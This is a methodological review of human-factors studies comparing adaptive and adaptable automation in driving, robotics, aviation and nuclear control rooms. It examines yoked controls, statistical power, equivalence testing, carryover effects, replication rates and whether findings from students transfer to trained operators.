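Parasuraman and colleagues also argue that adaptive automation evens out differences between people. In one set of missions, 13 people received help and caught up with the three who had not needed it. However, the program had selected those three for their high scores on only four map changes. People selected for a high score on such a short test tend to do less well on the next one, so the groups would probably have moved closer together even without the help.

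### What people know and where the system starts

An adaptive system often uses information that the operator doesn't have. Melman and colleagues addressed this problem by showing drivers in the adaptable condition an arrow on the dashboard whenever their setting differed from the one the car would have used. This rules out the explanation that the result in the curves arose because the car had better information about where to switch.

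But the arrows also meant that the experiment tested adaptable control with prompts, rather than adaptable control alone. Drivers used roughly the same settings in both conditions, and Melman and colleagues say this could mean either that the switching points suited them or that they followed the arrows. They suspect that people would follow such advice less often in their own cars. Without prompts, drivers might have spent longer on the wrong setting.

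In Montgomery's second experiment, the number of gauges reset differed between unprompted adaptable control and automatic takeover, and adding prompts to adaptable control closed a little under half of that gap. The prompts were hard to ignore, because if a student did not respond to the tone and performance stayed poor, the mode display changed from white to blue, green, yellow and finally red. Students in the prompted mode also received a signal to take the gauges back, while those in the automatic mode chose when to do so, so the rest of the gap has more than one possible cause.

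The default setting matters most when people rarely use their controls. In the gearbox experiment, the adaptable robot started at 65% of its maximum speed, which was the static robot's constant speed. Participants changed the speed only 1.07 times on average, and one never did. For that person, the adaptable condition differed from the static one only in having the buttons. On a scale from 1 to 5, people with the buttons rated the robot's apparent ability to adapt to their needs at 2.4 on average, compared with 3.7 in the adaptive group and 1.5 in the static group.

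Excluding participants also somewhat weakened random assignment in the gearbox experiment. The researchers recruited 31 people but excluded four after asking participants whether the robot's speed had been fixed, automatic or under their own control. People who don't notice how a system works may also benefit least from it, so leaving them out can make a control mode look more effective than it would be among everyone who received it.

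In the brain-signal study, the default was manual control. Bailey and colleagues let participants in the adaptable group automate the tracking task by pressing the space bar, but the automation switched off after ten seconds. Most participants used it only about 7% of the time, although a few used it as much as 40%. Over the 45 minutes of testing, 7% amounts to about 19 presses. A system that stayed automatic until the operator switched it off might have produced a very different result.

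Low use of adaptable automation is a legitimate finding if operators would behave the same way at work. But if a scoring rule, an awkward control or a lack of practice causes it, the result is misleading because the experiment provides little evidence about people who use the automation as intended.

### The work of deciding

Adaptable automation always requires people to decide when to use it, but the design of the controls affects how much work this takes. In the brain-signal study, each press of the space bar turned on the automation for ten seconds, so a minute's rest from tracking took six presses. Ten seconds was the automation's average duration in the adaptive experiment, and Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that a longer or self-chosen duration might have worked better. Drivers in the steering experiment had less to do, because one press changed the setting until they pressed again.

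Bailey and colleagues found that people who switched more often tracked less accurately and reported more workload, and concluded that the extra decisions used up attention. It is just as plausible that people switched more often because they were struggling and wanted help. The workload analysis also appears to count each of the 18 people three times, once per trial, although each rated workload only once.

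A yoked control gives better evidence because it separates the effect of the decision from the effect of the automation that follows. One participant works with the live system, and the computer records the time of every shift. A second participant does the same tasks while the computer replays those shifts at the same times. Both receive the same amount and pattern of automation, but only the first participant's state or decisions determine it.

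Research on brain signals has long used this method. Prinzel (1998), in *A Psychophysiological Assessment of the Efficacy of Event-Related Potentials and Electroencephalogram*, found larger brain responses in an adaptive group than in yoked and control groups. The yoked group had the same pattern of shifts as the adaptive group, so the amount of automation cannot explain its smaller responses. Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001), in *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*, randomly assigned 36 people to an adaptive group, a yoked group or another control group.

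Yoking has limits, however. The replayed shifts match neither when the partner needs help nor how much help the partner needs overall. For example, a skilled person paired with someone who struggles may receive far too much automation. The shifts also seem arbitrary to the partner, which could be worse than having no shifts at all. An adaptive system that beats its yoked control may therefore still be no better than a sensible fixed schedule, and the comparison does not test adaptable control.

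When the live participant has adaptable control, a yoked comparison also measures only the net effect of several differences between the live and yoked participants. The live participant has to decide on each shift and press the button, but also knows when the shift is coming and may enjoy being in charge.

### Two brain-signal experiments side by side

Bailey and colleagues used a yoked group in each of their two experiments. In the first, the computer calculated an index of engagement from four scalp electrodes. The index rises when fast brain waves are strong relative to slower ones. The computer switched the tracking task between manual and automatic according to the participant's index, to keep engagement steady. In the second experiment, participants used the space bar and wore no electrodes.

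Each experiment recruited 40 students and analyzed data from 36, with 18 in each group. Nobody was randomly assigned to adaptive or adaptable control, because the two conditions belonged to separate experiments. The students in the two experiments could have differed in ability or motivation, and only one experiment had students wear gel and electrodes on their heads.

| Group | What switched the tracking task | Workload, 0–100 | Error in managing resources | Gauge readings recalled |
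|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Own brain signals | 58.6 | 160 | 68% |
| Yoked to adaptive | Partner's brain signals | 63.3 | 146 | 61% |
| Adaptable | Own button presses | 73.5 | 183 | 64% |
| Yoked to adaptable | Partner's button presses | 60.5 | 128 | 71% |

According to the study's preprint, the adaptive and adaptable groups differed significantly only in workload. People with adaptable control managed resources significantly less well than their own yoked partners. The study therefore does not establish that adaptive control improves other tasks more than adaptable control does. The benefit for complacent people's knowledge of the gauges also came from a comparison with a yoked group, in the first experiment.

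The yoked groups also help explain the difference in workload. People with adaptable control rated their workload 13 points higher than partners who received the same automation, so the amount and timing of automation cannot explain this difference, which makes up most of the 15-point gap between the adaptable and adaptive groups. In the first experiment, people whose own brain signals set the shifts rated their workload only 5 points lower than their partners did, and this difference was not significant. The main finding is therefore that using the button added to workload, while the evidence that the brain-signal trigger reduced it is much weaker.

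The two yoked groups differed by only 3 points, even though one wore electrodes and the other did not. This makes it less likely that the electrodes or the separate recruitment produced the main result. But the check is weak, because with 18 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about ±11 points. Randomly assigning all 72 people to the four groups would have been a much better safeguard.

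The automation was on so little that the adaptable group and their partners both did most of the tracking by hand. The extra workload therefore probably came less from pressing the space bar than from repeatedly considering whether to press it. Bailey and colleagues give a similar explanation, that participants had to monitor their own performance as well as do the tasks.

### Outcomes that the control mode sets directly

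Some measures change with the control mode even if people work in the same way. For example, the gearbox experiment measured performance only by how long the robot took to do its part of the work. The static robot took 446 seconds at 65% of its maximum speed. If it was moving the whole time, the same movements at full speed would take about 290 seconds, less than the adaptive robot's 320.

The adaptive robot's advantage over the static one therefore reflects its speed settings at least as much as any improvement in teamwork. The researchers warn of this, but they used the measure because they recorded no other objective indicator of performance. A manufacturer might still care about the saving, but could get much of it by running the static robot faster, if that were safe.

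Cabrall and colleagues faced a similar problem in their driving experiment. Their main measure was the car's average distance from the centre of the lane, which was close to zero whenever the computer steered. More automatic steering therefore improved the score even if the driver steered no better. The researchers added a second measure that covered only manual driving.

Leaving the computer's steering out of the score creates another difference between the conditions. When the computer took over from distracted drivers, their remaining manual driving came mostly from moments when they were watching the road. In the fully manual condition, drivers also had to steer while changing a CD. The two scores therefore measure driving under different demands. It would be fairer to compare all conditions over the same stretches of road and report the computer's contribution separately.

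### Does it matter if the whole system works?

A designer may object that nobody buys a control mode on its own. An adaptive car comes with a trigger, a default and a display, while an adaptable one comes with buttons and perhaps some advice. If one complete system leads to better driving than another, the designer can choose it without knowing which component caused the improvement. On this view, only researchers need yoked controls and matched amounts of automation.

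The objection holds when the experiment compares systems people would actually use, designed with similar care. It also requires fair assignment and an outcome that matters in itself, such as staying in the lane. The steering experiment comes close to meeting these conditions. A manufacturer choosing between a map-based trigger and buttons with arrows could learn something from it about young drivers in a simulator, even without knowing how much of the benefit came from better settings and how much from fewer decisions.

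Comparing two whole systems is not enough when researchers generalise from them to all adaptive and adaptable automation, or when the designer can still change the components. For example, a designer who learns that most of the benefit comes from prompts could keep the prompts and leave the decision to the operator. The results from Bailey and colleagues can help a designer choose between the brain-signal system and a button that works for ten seconds, but a designer planning an ordinary on/off switch needs another experiment.

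## How large an effect could these samples detect?

Most of the direct comparisons of adaptive and adaptable automation had between 6 and 24 people in each condition. Samples of this size can reveal large differences between control modes but often miss moderate ones. When a difference does reach statistical significance, its estimated size tends to be too large.

### From sample size to detectable effect

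Statistical power is the chance that an experiment gives a significant result if a real effect of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which leaves a one-in-five risk of missing the effect, and accept a 5% risk of a false positive when no effect exists. *Have I Got the Power?* (Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues, 2022) traces this balance to the statistician Jacob Cohen.

The sample an experiment needs depends on how much group averages vary by chance. With n people in each of two groups, the difference between the averages has a standard error of √(2/n), measured in standard deviations. If the modes do not really differ, chance produces a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors only 5% of the time, so that is the threshold for significance. A true effect exactly at the threshold would pass it only half the time, because results scatter evenly above and below the true value.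 For an 80% chance, the true effect must lie another 0.84 standard errors higher:

d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n), so n = 15.7 / d².

Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, rounded the number up to 16 so that statisticians could remember the rule in meetings. The formula can also be solved for the minimum detectable effect, the smallest effect that a given sample would detect with 80% power.

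The rule gives about 63 people per group for d = 0.5 and 128 for d = 0.35. These numbers are slightly too low because researchers also have to estimate the standard deviation from the same sample. Lehr calculated that when the rule gives only six people per group, the real power is 72%. Correcting for this raises the numbers to 64 and about 130. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) used the figure of 130 per group to plan a series of experiments, and recruited 150 per condition to allow for technical problems online.

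The experiments on control modes were much smaller. The table applies the corrected calculation to a single comparison between two conditions, on the assumption that the 36 participants in the Swiss cabin experiment were divided equally.

| Experiment | People compared | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* | 6 adaptive, 11 adaptable | d = 1.5 |
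| Swiss cabin experiment | 12 in each group | d = 1.2 |
| Bailey and colleagues | 18 in each group | d = 0.96 |
| Montgomery, experiment 1 | 17 in both modes | d_z = 0.72 |
| Montgomery, experiment 2 | 18 in both modes | d_z = 0.70 |
| Melman and colleagues; Army pilots | 24 in both modes | d_z = 0.60 |

If workload ratings have a standard deviation of 16 points, experiments with groups of 12 can reliably detect only differences of about 19 points or more on the 100-point NASA-TLX. A real difference of 8 points would produce a significant result in only about 22% of such experiments.

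The within-person experiments were more sensitive than one would expect from their sample sizes. If participants' ratings under the two modes correlate at 0.8, a d_z of 0.60 corresponds to a difference of about 6 points. A between-group experiment would need about 110 people per group to detect the same difference.

Testing several comparisons raises the minimum again. Melman and colleagues made four comparisons on each measure and lowered their significance threshold accordingly, so an observed d_z had to exceed 0.55 to be significant. A true effect of that size would have reached significance only about half the time. A true effect would have had to be about 0.73 to give the test 80% power.

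### What a non-significant difference shows

An experiment this small can find no significant difference even when the modes differ considerably. If two groups of 12 had the same average workload, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 14 points in favour of one mode to about 14 points in favour of the other. The lack of a clear winner in the Swiss experiment is therefore weak evidence that the three modes work equally well.

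Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, cites a finding that about 38% of articles with non-significant results in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* concluded that there was no effect. The gearbox study contains a related mistake. People who controlled the robot's speed reported significantly more autonomy than those with the static robot. People with the adaptive robot reported a similar increase, but it was not significant. The researchers wrote that this result "could be understood equivalently considering the smaller sample size and higher variance", but a small sample and high variance make it harder to tell whether two results are equivalent. With 6 people in one group and 11 in the other, the difference between the two modes could be large in either direction.

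Researchers can use an equivalence test to check directly whether two modes differ too little to matter. They first set the smallest difference that would matter, such as 8 points of workload, which is d = 0.5 if the standard deviation is 16. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference of d = −0.5 or lower and the other to rule out d = +0.5 or higher. If both tests succeed, they can treat the modes as equivalent for practical purposes.

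Suppose an experiment with 69 people per group finds a difference of d = 0.10. The standard error is √(2/69) = 0.17, and the two test values are

(0.10 + 0.50) / 0.17 = 3.5 and (0.10 − 0.50) / 0.17 = −2.4.

Both are further from zero than the one-sided threshold of about 1.66, so the experiment supports equivalence. The 90% confidence interval leads to the same conclusion, because it runs from −0.18 to 0.38, entirely within the bounds.

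The figure of 69 comes from a formula like the one for ordinary power:

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² / 0.5² ≈ 69.

The 1.645 is the threshold for a one-sided test at the 5% level. The 1.28 allows each test a 10% risk of failing, which gives 80% power overall if the modes are truly equal. Lakens's exact calculation gives 70.

With 12 people per group, no result could establish equivalence within these bounds. Even if the observed difference were zero, the 90% interval would extend to ±0.70. Establishing equivalence is possible only with at least 23 people per group.

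Lakens suggests that researchers with no practical reason to choose particular bounds set them at the smallest effect they have enough power to detect. For groups of 12, those bounds would be about ±1.2, too wide to be much use to a designer.

A within-person experiment can estimate effects more precisely with fewer people. The Army pilots' average workload ratings differed by 1 point between voluntary and forced handoff. If the differences between each pilot's two ratings had a standard deviation of 10 points, the 90% interval would run from about −2.5 to 4.5 points, which would rule out a difference of 8 points. If the standard deviation were 20 points, the interval would just reach 8. The pilots' ratings are therefore better evidence of similar workload in the two modes, at least for that trigger and task, than the Swiss null results are of similar performance.

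### Why small studies exaggerate

Suppose the true difference between two modes is d = 0.5, and many laboratories each test 12 people per group. An observed difference has to exceed about 0.85 to be significant. Only about 22% of the laboratories would get a significant result, and those laboratories would all overestimate the effect by at least 70%. Their average estimate would be about 1.1, more than twice the true value. With 64 people per group, the average significant estimate would be about 0.56.

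Small studies can also get the direction wrong. If the true difference were only 0.2, about one in ten significant results from groups of 12 would favour the worse mode.

The exaggeration arises because researchers, journals or readers pay most attention to significant results. The gearbox study reported its non-significant results too, but a reader who remembers only the faster robot cycles under adaptive control is still selecting the significant result. In a simple test of 6 people against 11, an observed difference must be at least about 1.1 standard deviations to be significant. The reported difference was close to that threshold (g = 1.07), so the true effect may well be smaller.

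The same study illustrates that small groups give imprecise estimates of even an obvious effect. Robot cycles were shorter in the adaptive group than in the static group by g = 3.90, largely because the adaptive robot could move faster, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.13 to 5.66.

Selection of this kind probably contributed to the results of a large replication project in psychology. Spiegeloog's *Wishful Thinking and the Current State of Credibility in Psychology* (2024) reports that researchers who repeated studies from 100 papers in 2015 found effects half as large on average and replicated only 39 of the original effects. Bartlett and colleagues advise researchers who find a significant result in a small study to report that one condition *may* be better, that the true effect may be smaller than the one measured, and that more powerful studies should follow.

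### Does the best mode depend on stress?

Much of the argument about control modes concerns interactions, in which the difference between two modes depends on another factor. One example is the claim that adaptive control helps most when operators are busiest. To test this, an experiment has to measure the difference between the modes both when operators are busy and when they are not, then compare the two differences.

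Each difference has its own sampling error, so a comparison of two differences is noisier than either one. Suppose adaptive control is better by 0.5 standard deviations under stress and no better in calm conditions. If different people work in each of the four combinations of mode and stress, the experiment needs about 126 people per combination, or about 500 in total. By the same formula, a simple comparison of two modes that differ by 0.5 standard deviations needs only about 126 people in total.

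If the advantage shrinks to 0.25 in calm conditions but does not disappear, the total rises to about 2,000 because, as Lehr mentions, an experiment needs four times the sample to detect half the difference.

The Swiss experiment eased this problem by testing each person both in noise and in quiet. If people's changes in workload between quiet and noise had a standard deviation of 10 points, groups of 12 would be enough to reliably detect a 12-point increase in the workload gap between two modes due to noise. Detecting a 4-point increase would have taken about 100 people per group.

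Dividing a sample into subgroups makes it harder to detect an effect. Bailey and colleagues found that the brain-signal trigger helped complacent people, but they had only 36 participants in two groups. If half of each group scored high on complacency, there were only nine people for each combination of group and complacency level. The experiment would then have had 80% power only if the benefit differed between high and low scorers by at least about 1.9 standard deviations. The finding justifies another experiment, but it is weak grounds for choosing automation according to an operator's personality.

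### Ten chances to find something

Most of these experiments measured many outcomes, which raises the chance of a false positive. If two modes do not differ at all, one test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive, and ten independent tests have about a 40% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The chance is lower when the outcomes are correlated, as workload and fatigue usually are.

The experiment with Army pilots measured at least nine outcomes: scores on four tasks, workload, three levels of situation awareness, and trust. Radio performance and two levels of situation awareness differed significantly between voluntary and forced handoff. Nine independent tests would produce three or more false positives by chance less than 1% of the time, so chance is unlikely to explain all three results, though any one of them could still be a false positive.

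Melman and colleagues corrected for the four comparisons on each measure, but they used four measures on each of three stretches of road, which makes 12 comparisons of adaptive with adaptable steering. If these were independent and no real differences existed, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 14%, even at the corrected threshold. However, effort and two measures of lane-keeping all favoured adaptive control in the curves, which makes a chance finding less likely, though the two lane-keeping measures overlap.

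Researchers can reduce the risk of false positives with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. In small experiments, this greatly reduces power. With ten tests and 12 people per group, the minimum detectable effect rises from 1.2 to about 1.6.

Researchers lose less statistical power if they choose one or two primary outcomes before looking at the data and treat the rest as leads for later research. The gearbox study's designated primary outcomes were flow and task demands. Its adaptive and adaptable groups differed on cycle time, a secondary outcome.

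### When a small sample can be enough

The best justification for a small sample is a within-person design. If ratings under the two modes correlate at 0.8, about 15 people working under both modes are enough to detect a difference of d = 0.5, whereas a between-group design would need 128.

Researchers can also gain power by measuring each person more thoroughly. *Power Contours* (Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues, 2020) examines how power depends on both the number of participants and the number of trials each one completes. Suppose the real benefit of a mode varies among operators with a standard deviation of 5 points, and random variation in any one comparison has a standard deviation of 15 points. With 24 people, averaging four comparisons per person would lower the minimum detectable effect from about 9 points to about 5. Detecting the same effect with one comparison per person would require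 about three times as many people. *Here are some ways of making your study replicable* (2023) recommends learning more from each participant over "just dragging more people into a bare-bones study".

But repeated testing also creates carryover, in which experience under one mode affects behaviour under the next. Practice alone can have a large effect. In the gearbox study, the first assembly with the robot took longer than the later ones (g = 0.9), a difference almost as large as that between adaptive and adaptable control. Drivers in the steering experiment made slightly smaller steering movements as the session went on.

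Varying the order of the two modes cancels out practice effects on average if practice helps equally in both, but it cannot remove the bias caused by unequal carryover. Suppose that people who start with adaptive control learn from it when automation helps, and that this lowers their workload by 6 points when they later control the automation themselves. Suppose also that people who start with adaptable control carry nothing over. Since half the participants start with each mode, adaptable control would look 3 points better than it is, however many people took part.

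A test for unequal carryover compares people who used the modes in different orders, so it has the low power of a between-group experiment. The safest alternative is to analyse only the first mode each person used, but this loses the precision of comparing each person with themselves. An experiment with 24 people and two modes becomes a comparison of 12 against 12, and its minimum detectable effect might rise from 6 points of workload to 19. The steering experiment had four conditions, so analysing only the first drives would leave about six people per condition, enough to reliably detect only differences of about d = 1.8 or larger.

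Sometimes researchers cannot recruit more participants because no more exist. *Sample Size Justification*, a textbook chapter based on an article by Lakens, accepts limited resources as a reason for a small sample, as well as a population small enough that researchers can measure almost everyone. For example, if a plant has 20 licensed operators and all of them try both modes, the experiment can help that plant choose between them even if it provides little evidence about other plants. Bartlett and colleagues also defend small studies of hard-to-reach groups, provided that the researchers report the power and word their conclusions cautiously.

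A small experiment may also be enough if only a large benefit would justify buying a new system. A manufacturer that would buy adaptive control only if it lowered workload by 20 points could learn something useful from 12 people per group. But a nonsignificant result could not rule out an 8-point increase in workload, which might matter for safety.

The gearbox researchers did no formal sample size planning because their study was exploratory, intended to find hypotheses for later studies, and because building a working adaptive robot limited how many people they could test. Their results can help others choose what to measure next, but a confirmatory experiment should not take its expected effect size directly from them. An experiment planned to detect g = 1.07 would need about 15 people per group, which would give it only about a 26% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.5.

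### Power and replication in human factors research

Many researchers do not explain how they chose their sample sizes. In *Sample Size Justifications and Open Science Practices in Human Factors (2020–2024)*, Moussaoui, Marra-Dotts and colleagues (2025) checked five years of articles in *Human Factors*, a leading journal in the field. They looked for practices such as explaining the sample size, sharing data and preregistration (recording plans before collecting data), and most articles mentioned none. Bartlett and colleagues found that only 5 of 68 experimental papers on human-robot interaction from two conferences reported a power analysis.

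Reporting a power analysis does not necessarily lead to a larger sample. McKay et al. (2023), in *Low prevalence of a priori power analyses in motor behavior research*, reviewed 636 studies of how people learn and control movements. Only 13% reported a power analysis, and the median sample was 16 people in those studies and 17.5 in the others. Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Recommendations in pre-registrations and internal review board proposals promote formal power analyses*, found that recommending formal power analyses led researchers to do more of them but not to plan larger samples.

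Sample size calculations can be unreliable. G*Power, a widely used program, can return a sample of 34 or 128 for a design that combines within-person and between-group conditions, depending on which option the researcher selects. *An evaluation of reproducibility and errors in published sample size calculations* (2024) examined 95 published calculations, 71 of which could not be checked for errors because the articles gave too little detail. Human factors researchers are still developing easier tools, such as the web program presented in *SampleSavvy* (2026).

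Custom also influences sample size. *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) started from an approximate power analysis and rounded the sample up to 32 people, in line with similar studies. The researchers described their work as exploratory and interviewed every participant as a second source of evidence. Interviews can help explain how people responded to a robot, but using a customary sample size does not ensure that an experiment can detect the effect being studied.

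Replication can partly make up for small samples, because chance rarely produces the same difference twice. Doane, Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues (2025), in *The Prevalence of Replication Studies in Human Factors (2020-2024)*, found that 8.6% of the *Human Factors* studies they coded explicitly aimed to replicate earlier work, more than in some related fields. But about three-quarters of these replications shared at least one author with the original study, so only about 2% of all the studies were independent replications. The true figure may be higher, because *An investigation of the prevalence of replication research in human factors* found that researchers may not label their replications as such.

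De Winter and Eisma (2024), in *Ergonomics & Human factors*, expect most findings in the field to replicate reasonably well because it is close to cognitive psychology and perception research. They present this as an impression, and they also criticise the field for selective reporting, fragile tests of complex interactions, and results that barely reach significance. De Winter also worked on the steering experiment.

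Among the direct comparisons, Montgomery's two experiments come closest to a replication. In both, the percentage of gauges reset differed by 9 points between unprompted adaptable control and takeover by the computer. These matching results are stronger evidence than either small experiment alone, although both experiments came from the same project and used the same task.

The time each participant takes helps explain why samples stay small. The Swiss cabin experiment took seven hours per person, or 252 hours for 36 people. With 64 people in each of its three groups, it would have taken 1,344 hours.

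## Do results from students hold for trained operators?

Among the direct comparisons of adaptive and adaptable automation, only the Army experiment clearly tested professionals, and its pilots worked on a task battery designed to suit people who cannot fly. None of the comparisons tested whether training changes which control mode works better. The best-documented dispute about students and professionals concerns the degree of automation (how much of the task the machine does), not who should decide when control shifts. It still shows how much can go wrong when researchers apply a laboratory result to a real control room.

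### How training could change the result

Licensed operators know how their plant behaves, so they may notice sooner than students that a controller is doing the wrong thing, for example when the temperature doesn't fall after a valve opens. Experience also teaches people when to distrust a machine. In real work, failures often depend on circumstances such as bad weather or a faulty sensor, but in many experiments the automation fails at random, so participants can learn only how often it fails. An operator with adaptable control could use knowledge of those circumstances to decide when to hand over a task. That knowledge would be less useful under adaptive control, unless the operator could overrule the system.

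Professionals also have practised ways of managing their workload. Under pressure they postpone minor tasks, settle for solutions that are good enough or drop some work altogether. Deciding when to use automation may therefore take them less effort than it took the students who pressed a space bar for ten seconds of relief. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning quote a report on airlines that first prescribed fixed levels of automation for their pilots. After some experience, several of these airlines let pilots choose the combination of autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions that suited the situation. Pilots at such airlines practise adaptable control every working day. A forced shift might disturb them more than a student, because it could remove a task they had already planned for.

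But an operator can know a plant well and still be new to an automated system. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes a 2009 simulator experiment whose operators had never worked with automation that actively ran the whole plant. An operator with twenty years in control rooms would likewise be new to an adaptive trigger.

Trained operators also have more at stake. A student who fails to control a simulated plant loses some points, while an operator may worry about a licence or what colleagues will think. That could make operators check the automation more carefully, or make them reluctant to give up control even when they need help.

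Crews face a problem that experiments on single participants avoid. One crew member can watch the automation while another deals with a fault, which may protect the crew from losing track of the plant. However, a change in automation that one person orders can surprise the others. Adaptable automation lets "the person" decide on such changes, without specifying which crew member that is. Jamieson and Skraaning, working on plans for highly automated nuclear plants, found no useful guidance on whether one operator or the whole crew should deal with the automated systems.

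Finally, training programmes select people, so professionals may differ less from one another than students do. If adaptive control lowers workload ratings by 8 points for everyone, and the standard deviation of those ratings is 16 among students and 10 among professionals, the effect size is 0.5 for students and 0.8 for professionals. But if automation mainly helps people who are struggling, professionals will benefit less, because training programmes have screened those people out.

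### A trade-off found mostly in students

A 2014 meta-analysis pooled the results of earlier laboratory experiments on the degree of automation to test the lumberjack effect, the idea that more automation improves routine work but makes failures harder to handle. According to *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, it covered 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation on one or more outcomes, such as routine performance, recovery from an unexpected failure, workload or situation awareness.

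The original articles rarely reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment, once by degree of automation and once by outcome. It treated conditions as tied on outcome if they did not differ significantly. It then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation, and people perform significantly better with the highest degree than with the other two, which do not differ. All three pairs of conditions differ in automation, but only two pairs differ in performance, and in both of those the more automated condition does better. Then

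τ = (2 − 0) / √(3 × 2) = 0.82.

Averaged across experiments, a higher degree of automation went with better routine performance (a correlation of 0.51) but worse performance after the automation broke down (−0.34). It also went with lower workload (−0.24) and poorer situation awareness (−0.29).

This method has a serious weakness because it counts a large difference that narrowly misses significance as a tie, the same as no difference at all, so small experiments tend to produce zeros. It also gives every experiment the same weight, however many people took part, and the average doesn't show how many seconds an operator loses when the automation fails.

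The evidence of harm is also weaker than the evidence of benefit. The meta-analysis used one-sided tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. This is defensible because the lumberjack effect predicts a direction, but with two-sided tests, only one of these four results, the benefit for routine work, would have reached the 5% threshold.

The trade-off looked much stronger in six experiments in which the more automated condition helped to choose the action as well as analysing information. The correlation with recovery in these experiments was −0.90, but only two of the six supplied data on recovery, and both tested students.

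Only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students. Jamieson and Skraaning examined who these participants were and what they did. The last three columns of the table give the correlations between each outcome and the degree of automation, with a dash where the meta-analysis had no data.

| Experiment | Participants | Relation to their job | Routine work | Recovery | Situation awareness |
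|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone routing, 2009 | Military personnel | Outside their expertise | −0.82 | – | 0 |
| Drone scheduling, 2007 | Active-duty military personnel | Partly related, set in the future | 0 | – | 0 |
| Air traffic control, 2005 | Air traffic controllers | Their own job | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline cockpit, 2001 | Airline pilots | Their own job | 1 | – | – |

Only two of the 18 experiments tested professionals doing their own work, and only one of those measured recovery. The meta-analysis reported that participants' expertise made no difference to the trade-off, but with only one experiment on how professionals recover, it had almost no chance of detecting a difference.

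The zero for recovery in that experiment is also ambiguous, because the ranking method counts a difference that is not statistically significant as a tie. According to a critic of Jamieson and Skraaning, the 20 controllers performed somewhat worse with an unreliable aid for detecting conflicts between aircraft than with no aid. The p-value was 0.14, so if the aid had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur about 14% of the time.

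Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the meta-analysis may help designers of simple systems but offers little support for predictions about complex work. Their table justifies the point about complex work. However, most of the relevant cells are empty, so the table does not show that the trade-off is absent among professionals.

### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the predictions with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The data came from a 2002 experiment that was not designed to test the lumberjack effect.

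Eight crews of three followed procedures with the help of a computer. Each crew worked under four conditions, one manual and three with increasing degrees of automation. In the first phase, about half an hour long, the crew tested the plant's pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open, which the crew could remedy by closing a block valve. The crew then faced a new disturbance, such as a leak, followed by an automatic reactor shutdown. Both events activated the pressure relief system again, so the stuck valve mattered each time.

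Jamieson and Skraaning found that situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. They found no effect on workload or on how well the crews handled the failure.

Their 2018 slides add that the operators reported more difficulty staying "in the loop" with more automation, and rated their cooperation with it as worse. The slides label the first result as support for the lumberjack model.

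The sizes of these effects are easy to misread. The slides say that the degree of automation explains 30% of the variation in situation awareness, leaving aside stable differences between operators. That figure describes a steady upward trend across the four conditions. The overall difference among the conditions explains much less, as the reported test statistic of 2.68, with 3 and 63 degrees of freedom, shows:

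(3 × 2.68) / (3 × 2.68 + 63) = 0.11.

By the same calculation, the degree of automation explains 20% of the variation in reported difficulty staying in the loop and 41% of the variation in ratings of cooperation. The effect on the operators' complaints was therefore stronger than the improvement in their awareness.

### Five objections and the replies

Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems". Wickens and colleagues gave five reasons why they thought this conclusion was too strong.

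They argued first that the nuclear experiment used the wrong kind of failure. The lumberjack effect concerns people who rely on an aid that then breaks down or gives bad advice. In the experiment, a plant valve failed while the computerised procedures worked as designed, and more help from a working aid could well make a plant fault easier to manage. Another critic, who shared the other four objections, rejected this one because many real automation failures begin with a fault in the equipment that the automation depends on.

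Jamieson and Skraaning's own classification of the experiment lends some support to Wickens and colleagues. In a 2018 table they listed its task performance result under routine work, but in 2020 they presented the same experiment as a test of performance under failure. The plant had a fault while the crews' aid was working, so either label is possible, but whether the result contradicts the lumberjack effect depends on which one is used.

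The second objection concerned how situation awareness was measured. After each scenario, operators rated how important eight process parameters had been, and they scored well if they agreed with experts. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the stuck valve troubled the crews throughout the scenario, so the ratings reflected knowledge that operators had to keep up to date. They also complained of a double standard, because the 2014 meta-analysis had itself accepted indirect signs of poor awareness, such as failing to notice a wrong recommendation. The complaint is fair, but it does not show that ratings of importance measure whether operators knew the state of the plant.

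Wickens and colleagues also thought the operators' reports of being out of the loop deserved more weight. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that these reports could come from unfamiliarity with the new automation, negative attitudes towards it or a wish to please the experimenter. All three are possible, especially among professionals who may fear for their role. But each side gives most weight to the questionnaire that supports its argument. The ratings of importance and the reports of difficulty came from the same operators in the same scenarios, and neither measures how well a crew recovers.

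The fourth objection was that eight crews might be too few. For a comparison between two of the four conditions, eight crews give a minimum detectable effect of about d_z = 1.2, twice that of the experiment with 24 Army pilots. The questionnaire results look more precise because their statistics imply a sample of about 22 individual operators. But members of a crew experience the same events, so their answers are not fully independent.

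Jamieson and Skraaning conceded that statistical power may have been low for response time and task performance. They added data from two more scenarios from the same series of experiments, which by their calculation raised the power to 94%. They still found no effect, with p-values of 0.78 and 0.70. This is their best answer to the objection, although the analysis could still have missed smaller effects.

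Finally, the experiment did not measure the crews' routine performance, so it provided evidence on only one side of the trade-off and could not show whether automation helped when everything worked.

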